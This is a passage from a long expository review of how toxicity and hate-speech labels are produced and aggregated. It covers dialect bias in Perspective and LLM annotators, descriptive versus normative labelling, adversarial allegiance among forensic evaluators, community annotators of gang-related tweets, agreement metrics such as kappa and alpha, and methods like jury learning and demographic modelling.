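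For each post, coders said whether they would want a moderation system to report it as hate speech if the writer belonged to the group the slur targets, and if the writer did not. Chance and colleagues compared the share who said yes with Perspective's score for attacks on identity. For the n-word, the average gap was 0.42 if the writer was Black and 0.14 if not, so Perspective's scores were much closer to the coders' judgments of posts by people who were not Black. For the slur against gay men, the gaps were almost equal, at 0.31 and 0.30. One of the largest mismatches was for a post about smoking that used the word in its British sense of a cigarette.

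The coders came from professional networks for AI researchers, and only six of them rated the n-word posts, so these figures are weak evidence about Black Americans in general. But Perspective has a basic limitation regardless of the sample, because it receives only the text of a post and must give it the same score whoever wrote it.

### Language models as coders

Software has partly replaced the people who label text for toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues describe how researchers used Perspective's scores as labels for new datasets, trained language models on those labels and then used Perspective again to grade the models. A model that has learned Perspective's mistakes will do well on such a test. Developers have also used Perspective to remove toxic text before training language models. Because Perspective flags AAE too readily, this filtering leaves the models with less AAE to learn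 from.

Labels made this way can change without anyone rereading the text. Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time without publishing version numbers. When researchers used a later version to rescore *RealToxicityPrompts*, a collection of sentence openings for testing language models, about 10,000 openings changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way, reducing the number labelled toxic by 49%. The ranking of 37 language models on a widely used toxicity test also changed.

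Language models can now label text directly, but their labels also show bias against dialect. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) compared the ratings that 19 models gave to texts in AAE and in standard American English. All 19 rated the AAE texts as less professional in tone and their writers as less educated. Eighteen rated the AAE texts as more toxic, although the average gap was only 0.09 points, compared with 0.77 for professional tone. A developer who checked only the toxicity ratings could therefore miss most of the bias. The models came from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China, so switching models is unlikely to help as much as choosing different human annotators might.

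Some newer moderation tools, known as guard models, are language models that check text against a written policy, so a website can set its own definition of toxicity instead of accepting Jigsaw's. But, as Hartmann and colleagues note, whoever writes the policy then chooses the definition, and websites may change their policies as quietly as Jigsaw changed its model.

Guard models still confuse harmful words with harmful messages. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems, from a keyword list to two current guard models, in eleven languages. The test sentences had similar wording but different purposes, such as "We fought hard for queer rights" and "That's only natural for a queer like you". In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than a single native speaker at telling harmful from harmless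 sentences.

More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet. Two of the three authors work for Tuteliq, a moderation company that may benefit from showing that existing tools fall short. But their standard was modest, since a system only had to match one native speaker.

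## How coders judge conduct and people

Developers of toxicity classifiers usually ask coders to describe comments, and websites then use the classifiers' scores to decide which comments break their rules. This practice assumes that people who describe a comment and people who judge it against a rule will give matching answers. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption with rules simple enough that the answers should match.

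### Describing an object and judging it

The researchers wrote a dress code, a school meal policy, an apartment building's rules on dogs and an online forum's guidelines. Each rule listed three features, and anything with at least one of them broke the rule. For each setting, they chose 2,000 photographs or comments, and 20 crowd workers labelled each one in each condition.

In the descriptive condition, coders never saw the rule. They said whether each of the three features was present, and the researchers counted a violation if a coder marked any as present. In the normative condition, coders read the rule, said whether the object broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. The last column shows how much larger the average share of coders whose answers indicated a violation was in the descriptive condition than in the normative one.

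| Setting | Features that break the rule | Extra violations in the descriptive condition |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | High skin exposure; text or images; short shorts or skirt | Under 8 points |
| Meal | High sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Pet | Large; not well groomed; appears aggressive | 15 to 20 points |
| Comment | Negative about race, religion or similar traits; threatening; obscene | Under 8 points |

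For 11 of the 12 features, coders who had to judge the rule were also less likely to say the feature was present. Small gaps on individual features can produce a larger gap in the share of coders who report at least one. If coders say yes to each of three borderline features 20% of the time, and their answers are independent, 49% will report at least one. If they say yes 15% of the time, 39% will.

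The two conditions differed most on objects that people found hard to classify. They gave significantly different results for 37.8% of all meals, and for 63.3% of the meals on which coders in the descriptive condition often disagreed. For comments, the overall figure was only 3.5%, which chance alone could produce at the usual significance threshold. The evidence about comments therefore comes from the average across all 2,000, not from individual comments.

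Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether the gap between descriptive and normative labels arose because descriptive coders knew too little about the situation. In a third condition, coders still only described features but knew why they were doing so, for example to judge whether clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting". The gap with the normative condition remained in all four settings. The added context made no significant difference to the descriptions of meals and pets. For comments, it raised the share of objects with significantly different labels from about 4% to 10%.

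Two other possible explanations for the gap also failed, since it made no significant difference whether coders gave their verdict before or after marking the features, or whether they were asked about breaking the rule or complying with it. The researchers released the tasks in batches rather than assigning each worker at random, so the groups could have differed in other ways. But the gap persisted when they adjusted for age and gender, which they knew for some of the workers.

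Their preferred explanation is that people give the benefit of the doubt when judging whether someone broke a rule, because a mistaken finding could leave the dog's owner without a home. Wrongly describing a dog as large has no such consequence. This explanation fits the results, but the study did not test it.

### Why the trained models are harsher

The team trained models on each kind of label and tested them against the normative labels of new objects. In every setting, the models trained on descriptive labels had a higher false positive rate.

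Suppose 12 of 20 coders describe a dog as large, but only 8 of 20 others say it breaks a rule against large dogs. A model trained on the descriptions learns to give such dogs a 60% chance of a violation and flags them, while one trained on the verdicts learns a 40% chance and does not. Both models have learned their labels correctly. Training on descriptions instead of verdicts reduced accuracy about as much as adding 20% to 40% label noise or discarding 50% to 95% of the training data.

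The test treats the normative labels as correct, which favours the models trained on them. It shows that models trained on descriptions do not reproduce people's verdicts, but it does not show that those verdicts are better. A school that wanted its sugar limit enforced to the letter might prefer the harsher descriptive labels.

Extra harshness does not necessarily fall on one group. In a preliminary check on comments, the two kinds of model differed in their predicted rate of violations by 13.5% for comments that mentioned men and 14.6% for those that mentioned women. The gaps were largest for meals and dogs, where prejudice against a protected group is not an issue. A developer could therefore remove all group bias from a set of descriptions and still build a model stricter than the people it replaced.

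### From dress codes to law

Legal rules have a similar form, since a court can find a violation only if certain facts are present. But courts do not usually work like the descriptive condition. Balagopalan and colleagues note that juries normally return a verdict without first reporting what facts they found, and that US Supreme Court justices vote on a case before one of them writes the reasons. Software that detects facts and then applies the rule mechanically would replace this process with a different one.

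The experiment left out much of what makes legal judgement difficult. The researchers avoided features that depend on a person's intentions or require specialist knowledge. The coders heard no conflicting evidence, did not deliberate and knew that the rules were fictional. Courts also have explicit standards of proof, which already define how much benefit of the doubt jurors should give.

Even the direction of the effect may change. In an older experiment that the paper cites, jurors who first considered a factual question, how likely it was that the defendant had committed the act, were less likely to convict, whereas coders who only described facts produced more violations. The designs differ too much for a direct comparison, but a developer could not safely apply the 15-to-20-point gap to a legal rule as a correction.

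The paper mentions risk scores in bail and sentencing as another case where a factual prediction informs a judgement about what should happen to someone. The parallel is loose, because rearrest labels come from police records, not from coders' descriptions. Software that flags breaches of probation conditions would be a closer match. If its developers asked coders whether a person "associated with offenders" or "missed an appointment", it might report breaches that a probation officer who knew the consequences would have excused.

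### Items that officers and clinicians score

Many risk instruments also depend on this kind of judgement. Clinicians use the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) to assess traits such as callousness. As *Predicting Institutional Violence* explains, they score each of its 20 items 0 if it does not apply to the person, 1 if it applies to some extent and 2 if it applies. Evaluators often use the result to estimate how dangerous someone is. Like a count of past arrests, the score is an input to a decision, but it is based entirely on the clinician's 20 judgements.

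People who score such instruments often agree closely in research but less so in practice. In *A Latent Profile Analysis of Violent Offenders Based on PCL-R Factor Scores*, two research assistants scored the same case files. In *Reliability of risk assessment measures used in sexually violent predator proceedings*, Miller, Kimonis and colleagues looked at evaluators in real American cases, where a state asks to confine a sex offender in a mental hospital after his prison sentence, sometimes indefinitely. An early study of trials, summarised by Palo Alto University, compared experts hired by opposing sides. The table gives each study's intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when the scores are identical.

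| Instrument | Who scored it | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| LSI-R (general reoffending) | Research assistants | 0.96 |
| PCL-R | Research assistants | 0.92 |
| Static-99 (sexual reoffending) | Evaluators in real cases | 0.78 |
| MnSOST-R (sexual reoffending) | Evaluators in real cases | 0.74 |
| PCL-R | Evaluators in real cases | 0.60 |
| PCL-R | Opposing experts at trial | 0.39 |

An agreement of 0.60 means that about 60% of the variation in scores comes from differences between offenders, and the rest from the evaluators or chance. At 0.39, most of the variation comes from the evaluators or chance. Evaluators in real cases agreed most on Static-99, which relies mainly on recorded facts such as age and past convictions.

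Agreement between coders is not always lower in practice than in research. *Predicting Institutional Violence* cites field studies of the PCL-R with agreement from 0.45 to 0.92. But the gap also appears with other instruments. In *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, Brouillette‐Alarie, Hassan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 20 studies of tools that assess whether a person might commit extremist violence. Agreement, on a similar scale, was 0.76 to 0.93 in research, but 0.47 to 0.80 in one of the two studies of ordinary use. None of the 20 studies scored people first and then followed them to see what they did.

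The LSI-R, a general instrument covering topics such as work, companions and attitudes, also did worse outside research. Austin, Coleman and colleagues (2003) tested it in Pennsylvania in *Reliability and Validity Study of the LSI-R Risk Assessment Instrument, Final Report* and found that only a limited number of items were both reliable and related to recidivism.

Raters can agree well on a tool's total score but hardly at all on some of its items. In *Interrater reliability of the violence risk assessment checklist for youth*, staff scored written case descriptions, and agreement on the total was good. On one of the 12 items, however, agreement was 0.00 among doctors and psychologists and 0.02 among other staff. Figures this low can also arise when the cases barely differ on an item. Raters who agree can still be inaccurate. *An Examination of the Inter-Rater Reliability and Rater Accuracy*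 found adequate to strong agreement among trained raters of the LSI-R's successor, but their accuracy varied widely from item to item.

### Working for the prosecution or the defence

In the trial study, opposing experts' scores differed in the direction that helped the side paying them, which suggests that evaluators' errors are not random. But lawyers deliberately look for experts likely to support their case, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*. The gap might therefore reflect which experts the lawyers hired rather than a change in the experts' judgement after they were hired. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, call the first a selection effect and the second an allegiance effect, and argue that only an experiment can separate them.

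In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues ran an experiment on 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes the method. The researchers offered free training on the PCL-R and Static-99 to experts who would return a few weeks later to score sex offenders' files for $100 each. When they returned, the experts spent about 15 minutes with a lawyer, who told a random half that he worked for the prosecution and the rest that he worked for the defence. All the experts then scored the same three main files, and some scored a fourth. Only four experts guessed that the case was invented.

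On each of the three main files, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave PCL-R scores that were, on average, about three points higher than those from experts who thought they were working for the defence. The largest effect in the study was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the side made no difference.

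The researchers also compared every possible pair of opposing experts, as a court might hear them. In 29% of the pairs, the prosecution expert's PCL-R score was more than six points higher than the defense expert's. Ordinary scoring error should produce a gap that large in that direction less than 3% of the time. Evaluators commonly treat a score of 30 out of 40 as the threshold for psychopathy, so a six-point difference can affect whether a jury hears a defendant described as a psychopath. The pattern was weaker but still present in scores on the Static-99, a more factual instrument.

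This is strong evidence for allegiance, because the experts were randomly assigned to the side they believed had hired them. The effect could be larger in real cases, where experts work with the lawyers for longer, or smaller, because they must defend their scores under cross-examination. Since every expert believed they were working for one side or the other, the results cannot show whether the prosecution's scores were too high, the defence's too low, or both.

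Experience and specialism did not predict who was affected, and the experts judged their own vulnerability poorly. When the researchers sent them the results, public-sector experts blamed private practitioners, older experts blamed younger ones, and newcomers blamed those with more experience.

Even experts who agree on a score can present it differently. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises a survey of 109 evaluators. How they reported and interpreted scores on a revised Static-99 appeared to vary with the side they worked for, including which group of past offenders they compared the person with.

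An agency that trained a model on old evaluations would need to know who had paid for each one. Using only recorded facts would avoid this problem, but it would not remove the bias in arrest records.

### Posts by gang-involved young people

Coders' knowledge matters most when they judge people whose lives are unlike their own. Researchers at Columbia University wanted to build software to find Twitter posts likely to lead to gang violence in Chicago, so that outreach workers could step in. They started from the account of Gakirah Barnes, a self-described gang member who died at 17 in 2014, and followed her contacts to other users. *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion* (Frey, Patton and colleagues, 2018) describes how the researchers hired two young men who had left gangs to interpret 185 of these users' posts and help train social work students as coders.

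The young men recognised one post, which appeared to deny a killing, as a line from a song by the Chicago rapper Lil Durk. In other posts they found threats. Clapping hands could stand for a shooting, and a user who was "smoking" someone might be naming his marijuana after a dead rival. A coder without this knowledge could mistake a lyric for a statement about a real killing, or miss a threat.

Context can also change the meaning of more ordinary text. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (Rizvi, 2025) gives an example of a sentence that is hard to classify as prejudiced against autistic people on its own. The surrounding sentences show that the writer is referring to the debunked claim that vaccines cause autism.

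Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2019), in *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, compared labels from two students with labels from two Chicago residents recommended by a violence prevention organisation. Both residents and one of the students were Black. All four labelled 1,851 tweets that contained images, and each label could apply to any tweet.

| Share of tweets labelled | Student 1 | Student 2 | Resident 1 | Resident 2 |
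|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 2.9% | 4.8% | 13.4% | 20.3% |
| Loss | 15.9% | 15.3% | 18.6% | 11.8% |
| Substance use | 11.7% | 17.2% | 12.6% | 12.3% |

The residents saw far more aggression in the tweets than the outsiders did. When the two groups disagreed about whether a tweet was aggressive, the residents were the ones who saw aggression about 95% of the time. Many of these disagreements involved hand gestures. The groups disagreed on 19% of all tweets but on 42% of those that showed a gesture. In interviews, the residents explained that "throwing up" a gang's sign shows support for the gang, while "throwing down" the same sign insults it.

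Gestures caused no extra disagreement between the students, because neither student connected them with aggression. Hiring more students would probably not have revealed the problem. But when a picture showed a joint and the groups disagreed about substance use, the students had nearly always applied the label.

Patton and colleagues suggest that the groups feared different mistakes. For the residents, missing a threat could mean the death of someone they knew. The students may have worried about reinforcing a stereotype of young Black people as violent. The explanation for the gap between descriptions and verdicts is similar, in that people may require more evidence before making a judgment that risks the error they fear more.

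Each group had only two people, too few to separate the effect of local knowledge from personal differences. The students also had weeks of training, while the researchers deliberately gave the residents no definition of aggression. The data don't show which posts led to violence, so the residents' labels can't be assumed to be correct. The residents admitted some mistakes, and one of them labelled posts as aggressive 50% more often than the other. The two young men in the earlier study also disagreed at times, and Frey and colleagues doubt that every post has a single correct reading.

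### What a misreading can lead to

If a coder mistakes lyrics for a threat, a model trained on that label may flag other people who quote the same song. An outreach worker who receives the alert might waste a visit, but the police might open an investigation. Patton and colleagues cite a New York case in which misread gestures on Facebook contributed to the arrest of more than 100 young Black men, some of whom had no part in the crime. They also mention a Black student who lost his place at Yale after someone interpreted his Facebook pictures as signs of gang involvement.

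A missed threat can be worse. The same paper notes that police did not detect online threats by Dylann Roof, a white man who killed nine Black churchgoers in Charleston, South Carolina. A model trained only on the two students' labels would miss most of the posts that the residents considered aggressive.

The Columbia team decided to share its data and methods with community organisations but not with the police, partly because it expected police use to lead to more arrests of people of colour. That choice makes false alarms less harmful without making the labels more accurate. Its effect also depends on who controls the software, and Frey and colleagues cite a 2015 survey in which 94.6% of police agencies said they used social media in some way.

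Community coders' time is limited, so Patton and colleagues tested whether a model could predict which tweets the students and residents would label differently. Using only features of the images, the model did far better than a statistical baseline after training on just 50 tweets. A project could use such a model to find the posts its coders are most likely to label differently and send them to people who know the neighbourhood.

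## Disagreement among coders and how it is resolved

When the students and residents disagreed about a tweet, the Columbia team kept both answers because it was studying the difference. Most people who build datasets want one label for each item, so they need a way to measure how much their coders agree and a rule for reducing several labels to one, called aggregation.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items that two coders label the same way, but it can mislead when one label is rare. Suppose two coders read 100 comments and each flags 10 as toxic, with 5 in common. Their agreement is 90%, even though each coder flagged only half of the comments the other considered toxic.

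| | Second coder flags | Second coder does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder flags | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| First coder does not | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90% of the comments. But if each had flagged 10 comments at random, they would still have agreed on about 82%, because both would flag 1% (0.1 × 0.1) and both would pass 81% (0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the coders achieved:

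kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If each coder had flagged half the comments and they still agreed on 90%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) credits Feinstein and Cicchetti with describing how kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label is much more common than the other.

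Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement.

The expected disagreement is how often two labels drawn at random from all the labels would differ. In the example, 20 of the 200 labels are flags, so two random labels would differ about 18% of the time, and alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.18, or about 0.45. Alpha also works with more than two coders, missing labels and rating scales, where a difference of one point can count for less than a difference of four.

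Agreement about toxicity is usually modest by these measures. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives several examples. In one toxicity dataset, alpha was below 0.5 among both men and women. Moderators of a popular Reddit forum had a kappa of 0.46 and disagreed about 29% of the posts they removed. The reported agreement was 92% for the 2017 dataset of tweets that US crowd workers labelled, but a majority of coders called only 5% of the tweets hate speech, and the coders unanimously did so for only 1.3%. About three-quarters of the tweets labelled hate speech therefore had at least one coder who disagreed.

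High agreement shows that labels are reliable, but not that they are valid. Coders can make the same mistake, as the two students did when they both missed the meaning of hand gestures in the Chicago tweets. A team that hires similar people and drops those who dissent can raise its kappa without measuring toxicity any better. A low kappa is equally hard to interpret. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works on the subject, Xu and Jurgens (2026) note that kappa and alpha don't distinguish unreliable coders from items with more than one reasonable reading.

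### What a majority vote discards

Suppose a fifth of the available coders belong to a group that a certain comment insults, in a way that only they recognise. All of them would call the comment harmful and nobody else would. Three coders chosen at random will label it harmful by majority vote only if at least two belong to the group, which has a probability of

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ ≈ 0.10.

In 51% of such panels, no member belongs to the group. In another 38%, one member does and is outvoted. The comment is labeled "harmless" in both cases, so later users of the dataset cannot tell whether anyone objected.

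Hiring more coders makes the problem worse, because the chance of a "harmful" label falls to about 6% with five coders and 1% with eleven. Throwing out disputed comments doesn't help either, because panels of three would be unanimous about half the time, and 98% of those panels would call the comment harmless.

The same arithmetic also makes majority voting useful. If the fifth of coders who flagged the comment had misread the instructions, a vote among three coders would produce the right label 90% of the time. The case against voting therefore depends on how much disagreement is error and how much is human label variation, meaning defensible differences of reading or values.

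### How hate-speech datasets handle disputes

*Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) reviewed 135 datasets of hate speech and similar material in 36 languages. The table shows the most common ways of resolving disagreements among coders.

| Method | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Simple majority vote | 48 |
| Extra coders from outside the original pool | 27 |
| Discarding disputed items | 9 |
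| Meetings to discuss disputed items | 8 |

A few datasets use other rules, such as labelling a post hateful once the share of coders who say so passes a set threshold. When only some of a dataset's coders label each post, the number is usually two and never more than five. More than half of the datasets (78) come with no information about who the coders were, so readers cannot check whether the outvoted coders had something in common.

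Wang and colleagues argue that the right way to handle disagreement depends on what the dataset is for. Some projects use prescriptive guidelines, which tell coders to apply one definition whatever they personally think. A single label makes sense for these projects, although the definition still reflects the values of whoever wrote it. Other projects use descriptive guidelines, which ask for the coders' own opinions, and aggregating those opinions removes the variety the project set out to collect. The descriptive condition in the dress-code experiment was different, because those coders only reported features.

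The survey recommends settling disputes through meetings rather than votes, because a vote leaves the reasons for a disagreement unexamined. That is plausible, but the survey did not compare the quality of the labels the two methods produce, and a confident coder could sway a meeting even when wrong.

### Separating the sources of disagreement

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a way to find out why coders disagree. They adapt the measurement models that psychologists use for test scores:

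tendency to give the correct label = μ + β + ρ + σ.

Here μ is the item's true answer, β is the effect of its difficulty, ρ is the coder's stable tendencies (such as expertise or strictness), and σ is momentary noise from tiredness or distraction. If a coder says on Monday that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, and denies it on Tuesday, the difference is σ. If one coder always gets medical claims right and another always gets them wrong, the difference is ρ.

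This version assumes that each item has one true answer. For questions such as whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive, the researchers replace μ with μ + δ, where δ is the coder's stable interpretation of the item. Coders can still make mistakes, but a mistake now means giving a label that doesn't match their own view.

In a test of the framework on an existing dataset of 500 pairs of sentences, four coders decided whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote down their reasons. Two months later, the same four judged whether each label and reason, including their own, made sense, without being told whose it was. The table shows how much each source of variation mattered in three analyses, as standard deviations in log-odds. A value of 0.7 means a typical difference roughly doubles the odds.

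| Source of variation | Label differs from the consensus | Coder later rejects own label | Judge accepts a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Coder who gave the label | 0.30 | 1.19 | 0.13 |
| Occasion | 0.22 | – | – |
| Coder who judged the label | – | – | 1.08 |
| Particular pairing of the two | – | – | 0.48 |

When the researchers measured errors against the consensus, the item being coded mattered more than who coded it. The odds of departing from the consensus were nine times as high for ambiguous items, although this figure is partly circular because the researchers used the coders' labels to decide which items were ambiguous. The item hardly mattered when errors were measured against each coder's own later view, although coders were less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous items, with odds about a third lower. People who had read an ambiguous sentence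 differently therefore tended to stand by their readings, which is good evidence that some of the disagreement was not carelessness.

The researchers use the last column to judge whether there is one shared truth or several. If there is one, most of the variation should come from the items. If there are several, it should come from the coders who gave the labels and from particular pairings, because people who share an interpretation will accept each other's labels.

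Chew and colleagues conclude that assuming several truths fits these data better, but the results of their own diagnostic are more mixed. The judge was the largest source of variation, which may only mean that some people are stricter when checking work. The item mattered about twice as much as the pairing, and who gave the label hardly mattered. The pairings also include coders judging their own labels, so if coders tend to recognise and approve their own reasoning, this would look like a shared interpretation. With only four coders, one unusual person could change the result considerably.

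The researchers acknowledge that coders may agree because they learned the same shortcut or had the same training, and they describe the diagnostic as evidence of human label variation, not proof. It can still help a team decide what to do next. If difficult items cause most of the disagreement, the team should clarify its instructions or add context. If stable differences between coders cause most of it, the team should keep their labels separate and record who gave each one. Few datasets can support the full analysis, because it requires coders to label the same items more than once and to judge each other's work. Whether toxicity labels would give the same results as these sentence pairs remains untested.

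### Scoring a model against every coder

A classifier can look nearly perfect when tested only against the majority label. Gordon and colleagues (2021) instead asked how often a classifier's decision would match an individual coder's view.

They first had to remove slips, since a coder who clicks the wrong button does not hold a minority opinion. Jigsaw's dataset of 1.8 million comments includes about 100,000 cases in which someone labelled the same comment twice. If r is the share of repeated labels that contradict each other, and p is the chance that a label differs from the one the coder would usually give, then

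r = 2p(1 − p), so p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.

Among comments that 55% to 60% of coders called toxic, coders contradicted themselves 29% of the time, which implies a slip rate p of about 0.18. Slips make opinion look more evenly divided than it is, so correcting for them turns a 60–40 split into roughly 65–35.

The researchers then tested a real toxicity model and a hypothetical one that always predicts the label most coders chose. They also applied the hypothetical model to other tasks. AUC again measures how well a model ranks toxic comments above non-toxic ones.

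| | Tested on majority labels | Tested on each coder's usual label |
|---|---|---|
| Real toxicity model, AUC | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Perfect majority model, AUC | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Perfect majority model, share of "toxic" labels matched | 100% | 49% |
| Credibility of news articles, accuracy | 100% | 63% |
| Which meaning of a word is intended, accuracy | 100% | 99.7% |

Even a model that always predicted the majority label would miss half of the individual judgements that a comment was toxic. The choice of test made almost no difference for judgements about the meaning of words, on which people rarely disagree.

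The perfect majority model has the highest accuracy any classifier could achieve, but not the highest AUC, although Gordon and colleagues describe both scores as upper limits. If 40% of coders object to one comment and nobody objects to another, the majority label is "non-toxic" for both, but a model that gives graded scores could rank the first one higher. The figures also depend on how the researchers estimate slips, and another method gives the majority model an AUC of 0.81. Under either method, a near-perfect score on majority labels greatly overstates how many people would agree with the classifier.

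### A hundred coders for each conversation

With only a few coders per item, researchers cannot tell whether a disputed item divides people 50–50 or 90–10. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected far more labels for conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. In one set, 123 Americans each rated all 350 conversations on questions about harm, bias, misinformation and other problems. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters in each of 12 combinations of age and ethnic group. A second set has 990 conversations, each with about 60 to 70 ratings from people in India and the United States. Other researchers can draw small random panels from these ratings and see how often the label changes.

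The team removed 19 of the 123 coders from the first set, including people who had worked suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, used these data to look for reasons why the coders disagreed. They listed features of each conversation, such as a false claim or a change of subject, and fitted a simple rule-based model to each coder's labels. A rule might be that a reply is unsafe if certain features occur together. They then compared each coder's rules with rules fitted to safety experts' labels.

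Some coders misunderstood the task and marked conversations as unsafe because of what the user had written, when they were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply. Other disagreements came from gaps in the instructions, which did not specify whether a chatbot could change the subject instead of refusing, or ask a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts considered both safe, but a coder could reasonably disagree.

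A third kind of difference was between groups of coders. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot responded kindly before asking about Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older coders were more likely to accept it. The researchers also compared each group's rules with rules fitted to the overall majority vote. Most groups had rules that marked as unsafe some conversations the majority had called safe.

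These explanations are less certain than the disagreements themselves, because the researchers inferred the coders' reasons from their labels without asking them. The 43,050 ratings they counted also include those from the 19 coders whom Aroyo and colleagues removed, so some of the apparent misunderstanding may be carelessness. The researchers admit, too, that unclear instructions are hard to separate from different values. Someone who rewrites the instructions to say whether a chatbot may change the subject, for example, has to choose between the coders' views.

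### Alternatives to a single label

One alternative to a majority vote is to train a model on the distribution of labels, so that it predicts, for example, that 40% of coders would call a comment toxic. The prediction gives the share of coders who would object but not who they are. A comment that a random fifth of coders would call toxic gets the same prediction as one that only the members of a particular group would call toxic, if that group makes up a fifth of the coders.

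Another approach is to train a model to predict each coder's labels. The model learns to process the text from all the coders' labels, and learns how each coder tends to judge it from that coder's own labels. Developers can then combine the predicted labels however they like. Xu and Jurgens find that the most successful methods let coders differ but assume that they also resemble each other, which helps when each coder has labelled only a few items.

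*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) builds on such a model. A moderator chooses the make-up of an imaginary jury, for example six men and six women, divided equally among four ethnic groups. The software fills the seats at random with matching coders from the dataset, predicts how each would rate a new comment, and averages the predictions. It repeats the draw many times and reports the median result. It can also find the smallest change in the jury's make-up that would reverse the decision.

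Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries for a toxicity classifier. The share of non-white people on their juries was 2.9 times the share among the dataset's own coders, and the share of non-binary people was 31.5 times as large. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifier's decisions. The system predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a conventional model trained on combined labels. The choice of coders therefore matters, but whether the new decisions are better depends on whose judgement ought to count.

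Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, argue that when coders disagree, the judgement of the group a post targets should sometimes prevail, because its members may understand the insult better and have more at stake. Their model accounts for both the coder's group and the targeted group, and lets the user decide how much weight each viewpoint gets. With ten coder groups and ten targeted groups, it needs only 20 components, one for each group in each role, whereas a separate component for every combination would require 100, many with very little data. The model improved predictions on two toxicity datasets and requires only the coders' group membership, not detailed personal information.

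Giving the targeted group more weight does not always make moderation stricter, because outsiders often saw more harm in the *ModelCitizens* data than members of the group did. Averaging a group's labels can also hide the views of a minority within it, just as taking the majority label across all coders can.

### How well demographics predict a label

Juries and group weights are useful only if the chosen coders represent the people whose views the developer wants to include. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested how well a coder's background predicts their labels. They combined five datasets, including DICES, that together contain about 147,000 labels from 2,614 coders on offensiveness, politeness, safety, intimacy and sentiment. They trained a language model to predict each label from the text alone, or from the text plus the coder's demographics (age, gender,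 race and education), an ID number, or both.

For new texts labeled by known coders, demographic information helped a little and the ID number helped much more. Adding demographics to the ID made no substantial difference. For coders who were not in the training data, neither gave any real improvement over the text alone. The researchers found that demographics had helped mainly with coders whose combination of traits was unique in the data. Those traits worked like an ID number, so the model had learned about individuals rather than groups.

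*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion using more traits, including politics and sexuality. The table gives its F1 scores for predicting individual labels. F1 combines the share of the model's flags that are correct with the share of human-flagged items that the model finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Hate speech | Toxicity |
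|---|---|---|
| Text only, trained on majority labels | 0.415 | 0.486 |
| Separate output for each coder | 0.608 | 0.543 |
| Text and a list of the coder's traits | 0.687 | 0.616 |
| Text and traits, with extra training on who agrees with whom | 0.725 | 0.645 |

These gains are substantial, but they do not show that traits predict the views of new people. The researchers kept the training and test texts separate, but not the coders. Nearly every coder in the hate-speech test had also labelled training texts, as had at least two-thirds of those in the toxicity test. A long list of traits can identify a person even more precisely than four can, so the model may have used the traits to identify individual coders, as in the study by Orlikowski and colleagues. The text-only model was also at a disadvantage because it was trained on majority labels but tested on individual ones.

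Zhang and Çöltekin attribute an earlier negative result to a design that had too little data for each part of the model. That explanation does not fit the 2025 experiment, in which one model received all the traits together. The evidence better supports the conclusion that age, gender, race and education are little help in predicting how an unfamiliar coder will label a text. This can be true even when groups really do differ. If 30% of one group and 20% of another object to a comment, the best guess for any individual in either group is still that they won't object.

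*Jury Learning* avoids part of this problem because it predicts the ratings of actual coders rather than those of an invented typical member of each group. But if the dataset has only five non-binary coders, every non-binary juror will be one of those five, and choosing a more diverse jury will not add the views of anyone outside the dataset.

### Reaching one decision

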